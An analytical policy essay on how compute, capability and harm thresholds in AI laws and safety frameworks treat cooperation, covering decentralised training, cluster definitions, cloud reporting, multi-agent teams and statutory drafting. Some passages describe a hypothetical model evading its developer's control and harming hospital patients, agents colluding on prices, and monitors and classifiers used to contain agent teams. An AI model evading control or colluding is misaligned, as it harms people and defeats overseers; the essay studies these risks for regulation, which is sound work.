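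### The organiser, the contributors or the publisher

The organiser is the most natural choice to answer for the model. Covenant AI's team chose the model's design and training data, changed the training schedule when fewer participants than expected turned up, and did the final fine-tuning itself. It could also have estimated the total training compute in advance, since it knew the parameter count and had set a token target. This choice is consistent with the EU guidelines, under which the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider.

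However, an organiser may perform few of the operations itself, so it may not meet California's "has used" test unless directing other people's machines counts as using them. The organiser may also be a small company that can't pay for extensive safety tests, and it may not know who its participants are.

A future project might have no organiser. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which participants check each other's work and coordinate directly, with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They add that no training project had fully achieved this by 2025. A company organised INTELLECT-1, their example of decentralised training.

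Pluralis-8B went further, since no participant held the whole model and, according to Avraham and colleagues, no single entity orchestrated the machines. But a single program admitted machines and assigned them to stages, and Pluralis hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress. A regulator looking for an organiser would start with that program and those services.

An advantage of making each contributor responsible is that contributors own or rent physical machines that some country's courts can reach. They also joined knowingly, so New York's phrase "acting in concert" might describe them. But each contributor's share is tiny. If 70 participants had divided Covenant-72B equally, each would have performed about 7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Many leave before the model is finished, and a contributor who holds one stage out of seven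 can't test the model for dangerous abilities. Many contributors therefore couldn't fulfil a duty to evaluate the whole model, and imposing one would probably end volunteering. They could manage a lighter duty, such as keeping a record of what they supplied.

The case against full responsibility is even stronger for contributors who only run a model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters across an open network. Most of the participants' machines generated attempts at problems, which other machines used to update the model. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much computation as updating the model. The project also started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so a developer outside the network had done most of the earlier training.

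A third candidate is whoever publishes the weights. Publication is a definite act, it usually makes the model available to far more people, and the publisher can test the model first. EU law already attaches many duties to placing a model on the market. But when every participant holds a complete copy of the weights, as in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, any of them could publish it. Covenant AI also released intermediate versions, so there may be several publications to consider. A duty that begins only with publication would come too late for a danger that arises during training, and would never apply to a model the participants keep private.

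Perhaps nobody should have special duties. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind the leading ones and society develops good enough defences. They also see benefits in pooled training, such as making AI development less dependent on a few large companies. Imposing no special duties is reasonable for a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but it is harder to defend above a legal threshold, because a company that trained the same model alone would be responsible for it.

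For existing projects, the organiser is the best choice to answer for the model, since in each case a named company knew the run's planned size and could stop or change it. If no organiser can be found, the publisher would be a useful fallback.

### Where one cluster ends and another begins

A regulator can apply a hardware threshold without deciding who trained the model, but the threshold has to specify which machines count as one cluster. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 required reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Its interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 Gbit/s, with a total theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips have that capacity at the precision often used for training.

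*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with a far lower limit. Clusters with more capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. Chips would belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between machines, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Any one of these would be enough, whereas the order required both a single site and fast links.

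Neither definition depends on who owns the chips. An ownership test would create a third boundary. For example, three sets of chips with a capacity of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second each have a combined capacity of 1.2 × 10²⁰, which is above the order's threshold.

| Location | Connection | Owners | Executive order | Proposed treaty | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Fast network | Three | Together | Together | Separately |
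| One data centre | None | Three | Separately | Together | Separately |
| Three cities | Fast network | One | Separately | Together | Together |
| Three cities | Internet, for joint training | Three | Separately | Together | Separately |
| Three cities | None | One | Separately | Separately | Together |

In the first row, several parties contribute machines in one place, an arrangement for which Kryś and colleagues give no real example. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a plan that resembles the third row, in which a developer spreads one training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Under the order's definition, these sites would be a dozen clusters, even though they have one operator and one task. Researchers disagree about how far training on divided hardware weakens limits of this kind.

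Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the treaty's limits, which prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²². Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the prohibited level. Together, the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

The threshold of 16 needs more careful wording, because two standard servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16. The definition covers clusters "greater than" 16, but the article on consolidation describes the chips that may stay outside declared facilities as "less than" 16. The notes call 16 the largest unmonitored cluster allowed, so two such servers are presumably within the limit. The definition also begins with "any set of AI chips", which, read literally, includes unconnected chips. The rest of the definition would be pointless if the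 phrase meant that. Letting any set of firms count as a group creates the same problem.

The condition about joint work greatly affects pooled training. A sponsor of INTELLECT-1 who lent one server with eight H100s would be below the limit alone, but at its peak the project had 112 H100s working together, seven times the limit. In Covenant-72B, most participants would exceed the limit alone, since the organisers expected each to have at least eight B200s, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s.

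Pluralis-8B is the awkward case because its reported speed and efficiency imply a pooled capacity of about 41 H100s. Its machines would therefore form a covered cluster and would all have to be in declared facilities, even a gaming computer in somebody's bedroom. Scher and colleagues wanted to spare hobbyists, and their bandwidth limit does so because home connections are slower than 25 Gbit/s. But the words "networked to perform workloads together" would still cover hobbyists who train a model jointly.

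The treaty instead places the duties on states. Each state must ensure that clusters on its territory are in declared facilities and that nobody there exceeds the training limits. This works well for a data centre, which is in one country. Training above 10²² FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at "the training facility". All three pooled projects exceeded that threshold, and none ran at a single facility. The treaty would need either a rule on which state reports such a run or a ban on pooled training above 10²² FLOP.

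### What cloud providers could report

Many developers rent their computing power, so cloud providers may know how much each customer has used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers keep records on customers with very large workloads, verify what those customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments. Billing records and basic technical data would probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how many operations it has used, but they would not show what data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran.

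Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required identity checks for any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, according to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the federal scheme to American customers.

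Kryś and colleagues point out that the parts of a training run split across several providers would be hard to connect unless the providers shared information.

The main objection is privacy. A customer's computing use can reveal its business plans, and a provider that inspects workloads might see personal data or trade secrets. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can work out the type and size of a workload from information they mostly have already, without looking at code or data. This is a good answer to the worry about inspection but a less convincing one about disclosure, because a customer who accepts that its provider knows its bill may still object to a government or a rival knowing it. Heim and colleagues themselves call balancing confidentiality and risk reduction a critical challenge.

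The proposal also faces an antitrust objection, because a few large companies dominate the market for computing and some of them develop AI models or have close partnerships with developers. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these relationships in 2024. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be small, because the proposal would cover only providers with large-scale infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They acknowledge that the issue needs a broader analysis.

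Their reply works better for reports to a government than for exchanges between providers. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft told each other which customers were about to train large models, they would learn about their competitors' sales and, in some cases, about rival AI developers. Each provider could more safely report to a public authority, which could add up the figures, much as banks report cash transactions to FinCEN without sending them to other banks. The authority would still need a way to recognise that three customers were working on one model, such as requiring customers to name their partners.

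Limiting the scheme to very large customers weakens both objections, but it also leaves out most participants in pooled training. No sponsor of INTELLECT-1 would have had a bill anywhere near tens of millions of dollars, and people who use their own graphics chips have no cloud provider. A regulator may not need a cloud provider to estimate the compute used by openly pooled projects, however. Prime Intellect and Pluralis both ran public dashboards during training, and anyone who knows how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on can estimate its total training compute without knowing who supplied the machines.

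## When does a capability or harm threshold count a group as one?

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so safety policies also set thresholds for what a model can help people do, and some laws set them for how many people it might harm. Both kinds can depend on whether several people, events or copies of a model count together. In a capability threshold, the word "can" also affects what a number means.

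### How many people does it take?

"Fewer than five people can carry that piano upstairs" naturally means that a group of under five is enough. Buccola considers three things the sentence might mean:

- There is a number below five such that, in general, any group of that many people can do it.
- In general, any group of fewer than five people can do it.
- The largest number of people who can do it is below five.

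Only the first matches what Buccola and the speakers he consulted understand. The second would let us conclude that Ann can carry the piano by herself, since one is fewer than five. The third implies that five people couldn't carry it, which is absurd if four can.

This follows from his theory that "fewer than five" places the most informative number below five. Let P(n) mean "in general, any group of n people can do it". With a piano, extra people make the job easier, so P(4) implies P(5), P(6) and so on, and the smallest number that works is the most informative. If four people can fit in an elevator, so can three, so the largest number that works is the most informative.

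| Sentence | P(n) also implies | Most informative number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than five people can carry that piano upstairs" | P(n + 1) | The smallest that works | Four people are enough |
| "Fewer than five people can fit into that elevator" | P(n − 1) | The largest that works | Five people won't fit |

The word "between" makes it clearer that the piano sentence is about a minimum. "Between three and five people can carry that piano upstairs" is false if the job takes six people, but Buccola and his informants also find it false if two can manage. His sentence about 20 to 30 potatoes filling a sack is likewise false if ten are enough. Read literally, then, a rule for models that let "between three and five people" do something dangerous would leave out a model that lets one person do it, even though that model is more dangerous.

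The account assumes that adding people never makes a task harder. Buccola considers the objection that eleven people might not fit around a piano, and replies that they would still be strong enough to carry it. That reply is less convincing for a safety policy, where what matters is whether a group would actually succeed, because a large group may be harder to organise than a small one.

"Fewer than five people can do it" can also mean that the ability is rare, as in "Fewer than five people can read this script". The number is then an upper limit on how many individuals have the ability. When a model makes a dangerous task easier, the sentence can become true in one sense or false in the other. If the model lets two people do what used to take twenty, a small group is now enough, so the sentence becomes true in that sense. If it teaches thousands of people to do the task alone, the ability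 is no longer rare, which makes the sentence false under the second meaning.

### Whom does the model help?

"Any group of four people" also doesn't specify the group's skills or resources. Four students can do very different things from four experienced specialists with a large budget, so safety policies usually describe the people a model might help instead of counting them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied that framework this September and classified the Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a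 new version was on the way. The table also includes version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025).

| Policy and risk | Person or group | What the policy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Skill |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "a well-resourced team" | Resources and skill |
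| Anthropic, automated AI research | The company's whole research staff, whom the models would replace | The work of a whole workforce |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical threats | Novices at the lower level, experts at the higher one | Skill |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Nobody "guiding each step" | How much human guidance the model needs |
| Google DeepMind, lowest weapons threshold | Actors with low to medium resources | Resources |
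| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors who would face lower barriers | No fixed size, skill or budget |

None of these descriptions includes a number of people, which is sensible because one specialist may contribute more than fifty novices, and a group with enough money can hire more people. Anthropic does mention size in its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, it asks developers for a strong argument that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But the policy doesn't define "relatively small".

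The first Anthropic threshold covers "individuals or groups", so it is easy to apply to cooperation. A model crosses it by giving enough help to one person with a science degree, or to ten such people working together. A developer that only tests people working alone can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but not that it hasn't, because people who fail separately may succeed together.

The first threshold is less clear when one member of the group is an expert. If every member must have only a basic background, a group with an expert doesn't fit. It might instead fit the second threshold, where Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A group with one expert and no money fits neither description well.

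The second threshold uses both ways of counting people. A model crosses it if a team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting "one of a small number" of world-leading specialists. The team's members count together because they pool their money and skills, while the specialists count separately because each has the scarce expertise. Anthropic suggests that the "small number" could be in the hundreds, which is too many for a small team.

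Thresholds based on resources are the most sensitive to cooperation. Suppose three groups with $700,000 each pool their money. With $2.1 million, they could count as a well-resourced team, though none of them had millions alone. Under a description such as Google DeepMind's, pooling could instead make a group too rich for the category. A developer that considers only actors with small budgets, one at a time, could then overlook what several of them might do together.

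### Fifty victims in a single incident

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act originally had different numbers and no such condition.

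| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

Suppose a frontier model evades its developer's control and disrupts the computer systems of one hospital on Monday and another on Thursday. At each hospital, 30 patients die or are seriously injured. The 60 victims exceed the threshold only if the two disruptions count as one incident, because neither disruption exceeds it alone.

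SB 53 doesn't define "incident", but it is reasonable to treat the escape and everything that followed as one. Evading control is one of the kinds of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk requires, and the model evaded control only once. The hospitals, days and patients are different, though, and a newspaper would probably report two incidents. The argument for one incident would be weaker if the developer had regained control on Tuesday and lost it again on Wednesday.

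If two criminals who had never heard of each other used the same model to attack different hospitals, there would be two incidents. Using the same product isn't enough to connect the attacks, just as two burglaries are still separate if both burglars bought the same brand of crowbar. The case is harder if a single gang planned both attacks. The plan connects them, but a court could still call them two incidents with one cause.

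Even if the two events count as one, adding their victims together may count some people twice. If ten patients were injured at the first hospital, moved to the second and injured again, the total is 30 + 30 − 10 = 50 victims, and the threshold requires more than 50. An incident must also meet either the limit on people or the limit on money by itself, so one with 40 victims and $900 million in damage meets neither, although it comes close to both.

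Because the definition is about risk, a developer has to decide how to group events before any of them happen. Suppose it expects criminals could use its model in twenty unrelated attacks with 30 victims each. The attacks would have 600 victims in total, but the developer could conclude that no single incident would be large enough to meet the threshold. New York's original wording left more room to add such attacks together.

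The single-incident condition is well justified, because a model with hundreds of millions of users might eventually play a part in more than 50 unrelated deaths, and a threshold that counted them together would no longer be limited to catastrophes. Its weakness is that it excludes twenty separate attacks with 30 victims each, even though they are as serious as a single attack with 600.

SB 53's reporting rules partly make up for this. Developers must report a loss of control that causes any death or injury, so both hospital events would be reportable however one counts them. The 50-person threshold matters mainly for which risks a large developer's safety framework has to cover.

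The companies' own standards are much higher. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's numbers in separate compliance documents. For new weapons, it compares the harm to an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Even together, the two hospital events would fall far short of either standard.

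### One model or a team of models?

Users can also run many copies of a model together, so a developer has to decide whether to test one copy or a team. The clearest demonstrations of what a large team can do come from mathematics and involve AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but a computer couldn't check his 129-page proof as written. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), mathematicians began a multi-year community project in 2024 to write a version that a computer could check. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version, which dozens of agents directed by one researcher had written in 11 days.

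*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents, one leading 999 helpers, reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

If all 1,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in 28,700 hours, which would take a single agent more than three years. A test that gives one agent a week would reveal very little about what such a team can do in a day. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The one-agent test would be a poor test of that threshold too, because no company would try to replace its whole research staff with one agent.

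The mathematical runs don't isolate the effect of team size, however, because the second team also had a newer model and a better start, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the first run. Martin also doesn't compare the team with one agent allowed the same total amount of work.

An Anthropic study of software flaws comes closer to a fair comparison. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects and shared their findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the coordinated team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

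Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team found 254 that the independent agents missed. For a developer that wants to know what its model could find, those 254 flaws matter more than the cost per flaw, because the developer would have seriously underestimated the total if it had only tested the agents separately.

Teams may also behave badly in ways that single agents don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to harmful results in a group. In one experiment, agents coordinated prices by responding to public signals, without communicating directly. Testing one agent alone can't reveal collusion, because collusion requires at least two agents.

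The first practical objection is that there is no standard team to test. A developer must choose the number of agents, their roles, their tools and how they communicate, and any of these choices can determine the result. Early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project. A specialised platform solved that problem in the first run, and Martin reports that a shared database was enough in the second. A developer that had stopped after the early attempts would have concluded that the model couldn't produce the proof.

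More agents don't always help, either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, separate agents for each user did worse than one agent serving everyone. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped with the shared budget, and requiring agents to read their messages before ordering improved the group orders. These results are consistent with the Fermat runs, because the mathematical agents all had the same goal, while the agents in these simulations represented different users.

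They do undermine the assumption behind the piano sentence, that adding members never makes a group less capable. If four people can carry a piano, five can too, but a hundred badly organised agents may fail at a task that ten can complete. A test with four people settles whether fewer than five can carry the piano, but a developer might have to test agents in teams of one, two, three and four, because failure at one size wouldn't rule out success at another.

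Large tests are also expensive and hard to run. When Anthropic put about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The second Fermat run avoided this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. The task also suited a team unusually well, because it divides into many statements and a computer can check each proof. Many dangerous abilities are harder to divide and score.

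The test itself can be risky if a team of capable agents gets out of control. Martin writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain such a team. In the second run, the agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed their actions. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra at about 20% of compute.

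These objections are good reasons not to test every possible team, but they don't justify testing only single agents. A safety policy's description of the actor can help narrow the choice of teams. Someone with a science degree and an ordinary subscription might run a handful of agents, whereas a programme with millions of dollars could run a thousand. For each actor, a developer could test a team that the actor could afford, organised as well as the developer knows how.

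The wording of a threshold can also determine whether a team counts. OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". Those tools could include other copies of Astra, since Anthropic finds that agents already work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs. On that reading, an ability that Astra agents have only as a team still counts as Astra's. If the team combines agents from several companies, the ability is harder to assign to one model, and none of those companies may be able to test the whole team.

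## How should a threshold be read or drafted when it does not mention cooperation?

Suppose that Company A owns 60% of Company B, and that Company C is independent of both. Together they train one model, to which A contributes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, B 4 × 10²⁵ and C 3 × 10²⁵. Under an imaginary statute, "a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations" must file a safety report or pay a fine. The statute mentions neither affiliates nor partners. The result depends on which aggregation rule a tribunal reads into it:

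| Rule | What one adds up | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per company | Each company's own operations | 5, 4 and 3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Per ownership group | A and B together, C alone | 9 and 3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Per agreement | All the partners' operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Per model | All operations on the model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| "Fewer than three companies" (existential) | The two largest contributions | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |

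The agreement and model rules give the same total only because all three companies are partners. If A and B had released a finished model at 9 × 10²⁵ and C had trained it further without any agreement, the total would reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ only under the model rule.

The last row assumes that A and B are two companies. If the law treats them as one because of the 60% stake, the answer in that row reverses, because the project then has only two companies, and fewer than three companies used more than 10²⁶ operations. The ownership link doesn't lift A and B above the threshold in the second row.

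### What a tribunal would weigh

A tribunal would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, especially what the number measures. Suppose Ann and Ben wrote a 400-page book together, 200 pages each. Ann is arguably "a person who has written a book of more than 300 pages", but she isn't "a person who has written more than 300 pages of a book". The first phrase counts the pages in the book, while the second counts the pages Ann wrote. "Trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations" could be read either way, because "using" can describe the whole training or one company's part in it.

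The statute's purpose favours adding the contributions together, since a safety report is about what the model can do, and that doesn't depend on who owned the chips. Some texts state such a purpose. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, directs the official who updates its thresholds to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and to leave out the rest. This supports counting the whole model, but it is less clear that C, which did a quarter of the work, is a developer whose own activities present such a risk. The passage is also about how the official should set thresholds, not how to interpret existing ones.

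Other provisions of the same law can support the opposite reading. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), a man had filed five annual reports on his foreign bank accounts late. The law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for a non-wilful violation but didn't specify whether the violation was the late report or each account that belonged in it. The tax authority counted 272 accounts and demanded $2.72 million, while counting reports gave $50,000. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the penalty applied per report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties*. One reason, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) explains, was that Congress had expressly set penalties per account for certain wilful violations but not for non-wilful ones.

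The same inference can be drawn from frontier AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, for example, has an affiliate clause for revenue but none for computing power. That omission is a good argument against adding B's operations to A's, but a weaker one against counting all the operations on one model, because the bill's definition of a frontier model doesn't limit whose operations count. The imaginary statute has no affiliate clause at all, so the lack of one for computing power is weaker evidence.

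Because the companies face a fine, they would also invoke lenity, the rule that courts resolve remaining doubts about a penal law in favour of the person facing the penalty. Lenity gives them weak support in the United States, since only one other justice joined the section of Justice Gorsuch's *Bittner* opinion that relied on it. EU courts apply a related principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to tell from a rule what it requires of them.

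Lenity may matter more for counting violations than for reading the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. If A, B and C all had to file one joint report and filed it ten days late, the maximum penalty would be $10 million if that counted as one violation and $30 million if it counted as three.

If a regulator has published guidance telling partners to add up their operations, US federal courts no longer have to defer to it. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still draw on an agency's view under an older doctrine, *Skidmore*, which Jacobi and Mickel describe as the main way left for litigants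 to bring that view into a case. The Court noted that such views had earned particular respect when an agency adopted them around the time of the statute and kept to them. Early guidance on joint training would therefore carry more weight than guidance that appeared after a dispute had begun.

Even that weight is controversial. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) argue in *Against Deferential Skidmore* that such deference violates the federal Administrative Procedure Act and gives the government an advantage no other litigant has. *Loper Bright* interpreted that federal act, so it doesn't control how state courts in California or New York read their own laws. The European Commission will review its non-binding guidelines in light of the Court of Justice's interpretations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

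Guidance can also count against the agency that issued it. In *Bittner*, the Court considered public statements in which the government had linked the $10,000 penalty to a failure to file a report. A regulator that had told the public to count each company alone would have trouble fining C for relying on that guidance.

### Two presumptions for silent texts

A lawyer arguing for addition would say that a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations poses the same risks whether one company trained it or three. The companies agreed to produce it together, so they should expect to be regulated on their joint result. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duties by finding enough partners, while a company that trained the same model alone would still have them.

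The companies' lawyer would reply that the statute imposes its duty on "a company" and that no single company did what it describes. Legislators who want to cover groups can say so in the statute, as New York's did. A tribunal that adds the companies' shares together would also have to invent other rules, such as who files the report, who must disclose figures to whom, and whether C is liable if A conceals its total. C could be fined for exceeding the threshold even though it had no way to calculate the combined total.

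Both arguments can be right, because the first is mainly about which models the law covers and the second is mainly about which companies it can punish. If the threshold describes the model, a tribunal should presume that every operation counts, whoever performed it. If the threshold describes what a company did, the tribunal should presume that it covers that company's operations and those it directed others to perform, but not an independent partner's. The tribunal should set aside this second presumption if a definition treats a group as one person, or if there is proof that the companies divided the work to stay below the threshold.

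Neither presumption determines who must file. If A directed the whole project, A in any ordinary sense trained a model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a tribunal could fairly demand the report from A. If the three companies ran the project as equals, the model may well be above the threshold, but a tribunal should hesitate to fine any of them until the legislature or regulator has specified who files.

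### When the threshold exempts

Now suppose the statute requires every company that trains a model to file a report, but exempts "a company that uses less than 10²⁶ operations". A, B and C are all exempt if their operations are counted separately, but none is if they are counted together. When a threshold imposes a duty, the regulator has to show that the duty applies. Here the duty already applies to every company that trains a model, so a tribunal may expect A, B and C to show that they qualify for the exemption. Lenity still helps them, because narrowing an exemption exposes them to fines just as widening a duty does.

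Whether two companies would rather count as one depends on what the law measures. If it exempts projects with fewer than three companies, A and B would like to count as one, bringing the total down to two. If it adds up each company's operations, they would rather count as two. The rule of lenity would support them in both cases, but a single definition of "company" can't give them both results. A drafter who adds an ownership clause should therefore check how it affects every number in the law.

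A small-company exemption should relieve a company of the duty to file without removing its operations from the model's total. Suppose C's revenue is low enough to exempt it. If its 3 × 10²⁵ operations were also left out, the total would fall to 9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, and A and B would not have to file either.

### Model clauses and their costs

A legislature can avoid these disputes by writing the aggregation rule into the law. Each of the following clauses specifies the counting unit, the link between the actors, the period, what they have to know, and who bears the duty. The simplest counts per company:

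> A company that performs more than 10²⁶ operations in training one model, over any period, shall file a safety report. Operations that others perform on its instructions count as its own. The company shall keep records of both kinds of operations.

A company can comply with this clause from its own records and bills. The cost is missed projects, including that of A, B and C if they work as equals. Even two subsidiaries of one parent could split a model between them, unless one of them or the parent gave the instructions. An ownership clause closes that gap:

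> A parent and every company in which it directly or indirectly owns more than half the shares form a group. If a group performs more than 10²⁶ operations in training one model, over any period, the parent shall file a safety report. It is not a defence that the parent did not know a subsidiary's total.

The strict rule on ignorance is fair because a majority owner can usually demand the figures. But the clause still misses the example, since A and B reach only 9 × 10²⁵. It also gives companies a reason to set up joint ventures in which each partner owns exactly half. To reach C, the law has to look at what the companies agreed:

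> Companies that agree, formally or informally, to train a model together must add up all the operations each performs on it, before or after the agreement. Each must send its figures every month to the coordinator, which is the largest contributor unless the companies have named another. If the total exceeds 10²⁶, the coordinator must file a safety report. If the coordinator relies in good faith on a partner's false figures, only the partner is liable for the error.

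Here A would file the report unless the companies had named someone else. B and C would only have to send in their figures, which is a modest burden for companies of that size but a nuisance for someone who lends a project one server. The word "informally" is also a source of uncertainty. In Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, two lawyers warn that a multi-part qualitative test for which models the law covers would discourage innovation. An agreement "to train a model together" is at least narrower than "acting in concert", and it wouldn't cover an ordinary sale of chips. The clause misses C if it independently continues training a model that A and B have released. A clause that counts by model covers this case too:

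> This section covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of who performed them or over what period. The total includes operations used to train earlier models whose weights the model contains. Anyone who makes the model available to others or uses it commercially shall file a safety report, unless someone else has already filed one or the person could not reasonably have found out that the total exceeded 10²⁶.

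This clause misses the fewest projects, but it places duties on people who may not know the total. Someone who slightly modifies a downloaded model would have to investigate its history. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies creates a similar difficulty for investors. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, the rule prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and requires notification of others above 10²³, so an investor has to find out how much compute someone else used. The exception for people who couldn't have found out the total makes the clause fairer, but it also rewards developers who keep their figures secret.

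A law that is concerned with small groups controlling powerful models could instead use the existential reading:

> If any two companies together perform more than 10²⁶ operations in training one model, over any period, both shall file a joint safety report. Companies that train a model together shall tell each other their totals on request.

This is the reading of "fewer than three companies" in the opening table, except that it would need a separate clause to cover a company that exceeds the number alone. It does not cover A, B and C, or any other project in which no two companies' contributions add up to more than 10²⁶. For example, ten companies that contribute 2 × 10²⁵ each reach 2 × 10²⁶ in total, but any two of them contribute only 4 × 10²⁵ together.

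For a duty to assess a finished model, the agreement clause is the best of the five. It covers deliberate cooperation, places the duty on a company that can obtain the total, and requires little of the others. The legislature could add the model clause for models that independent developers build from one another's work, with an exemption for very small modifications. It should also expressly authorise the regulator to define terms such as "coordinator". The Congressional Research Service expects that Congress may respond to the loss of *Chevron* with more specific statutes or more express delegations of this kind (Barczewski, 2024, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*).

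### Regulating companies instead of models

All these clauses require someone to count the operations on a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would rather the law regulate large AI developers as companies. Their sample clause covers an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

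One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming difficult to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a developer uses a large model to find a more efficient design, then trains a small model with that design, should the small model count as large? Each state could answer these questions differently.

Their other main reason is that many risks come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A medicine rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so it makes more sense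 to regulate medicines one by one.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that company-based thresholds may catch huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI, because they may not separate a firm's AI work from the rest of its business. This is a serious problem for a revenue test, but it largely disappears if the law counts only spending on AI development, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

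They worry more about the objection that, if dangerous abilities spread to models far behind the frontier, a spending threshold would miss many of the developers who matter. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. They admit that they have no very good answer for the others, though they recommend investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack. A spending threshold may also miss pooled projects, even when their models are close to the frontier, because each participant can spend little.

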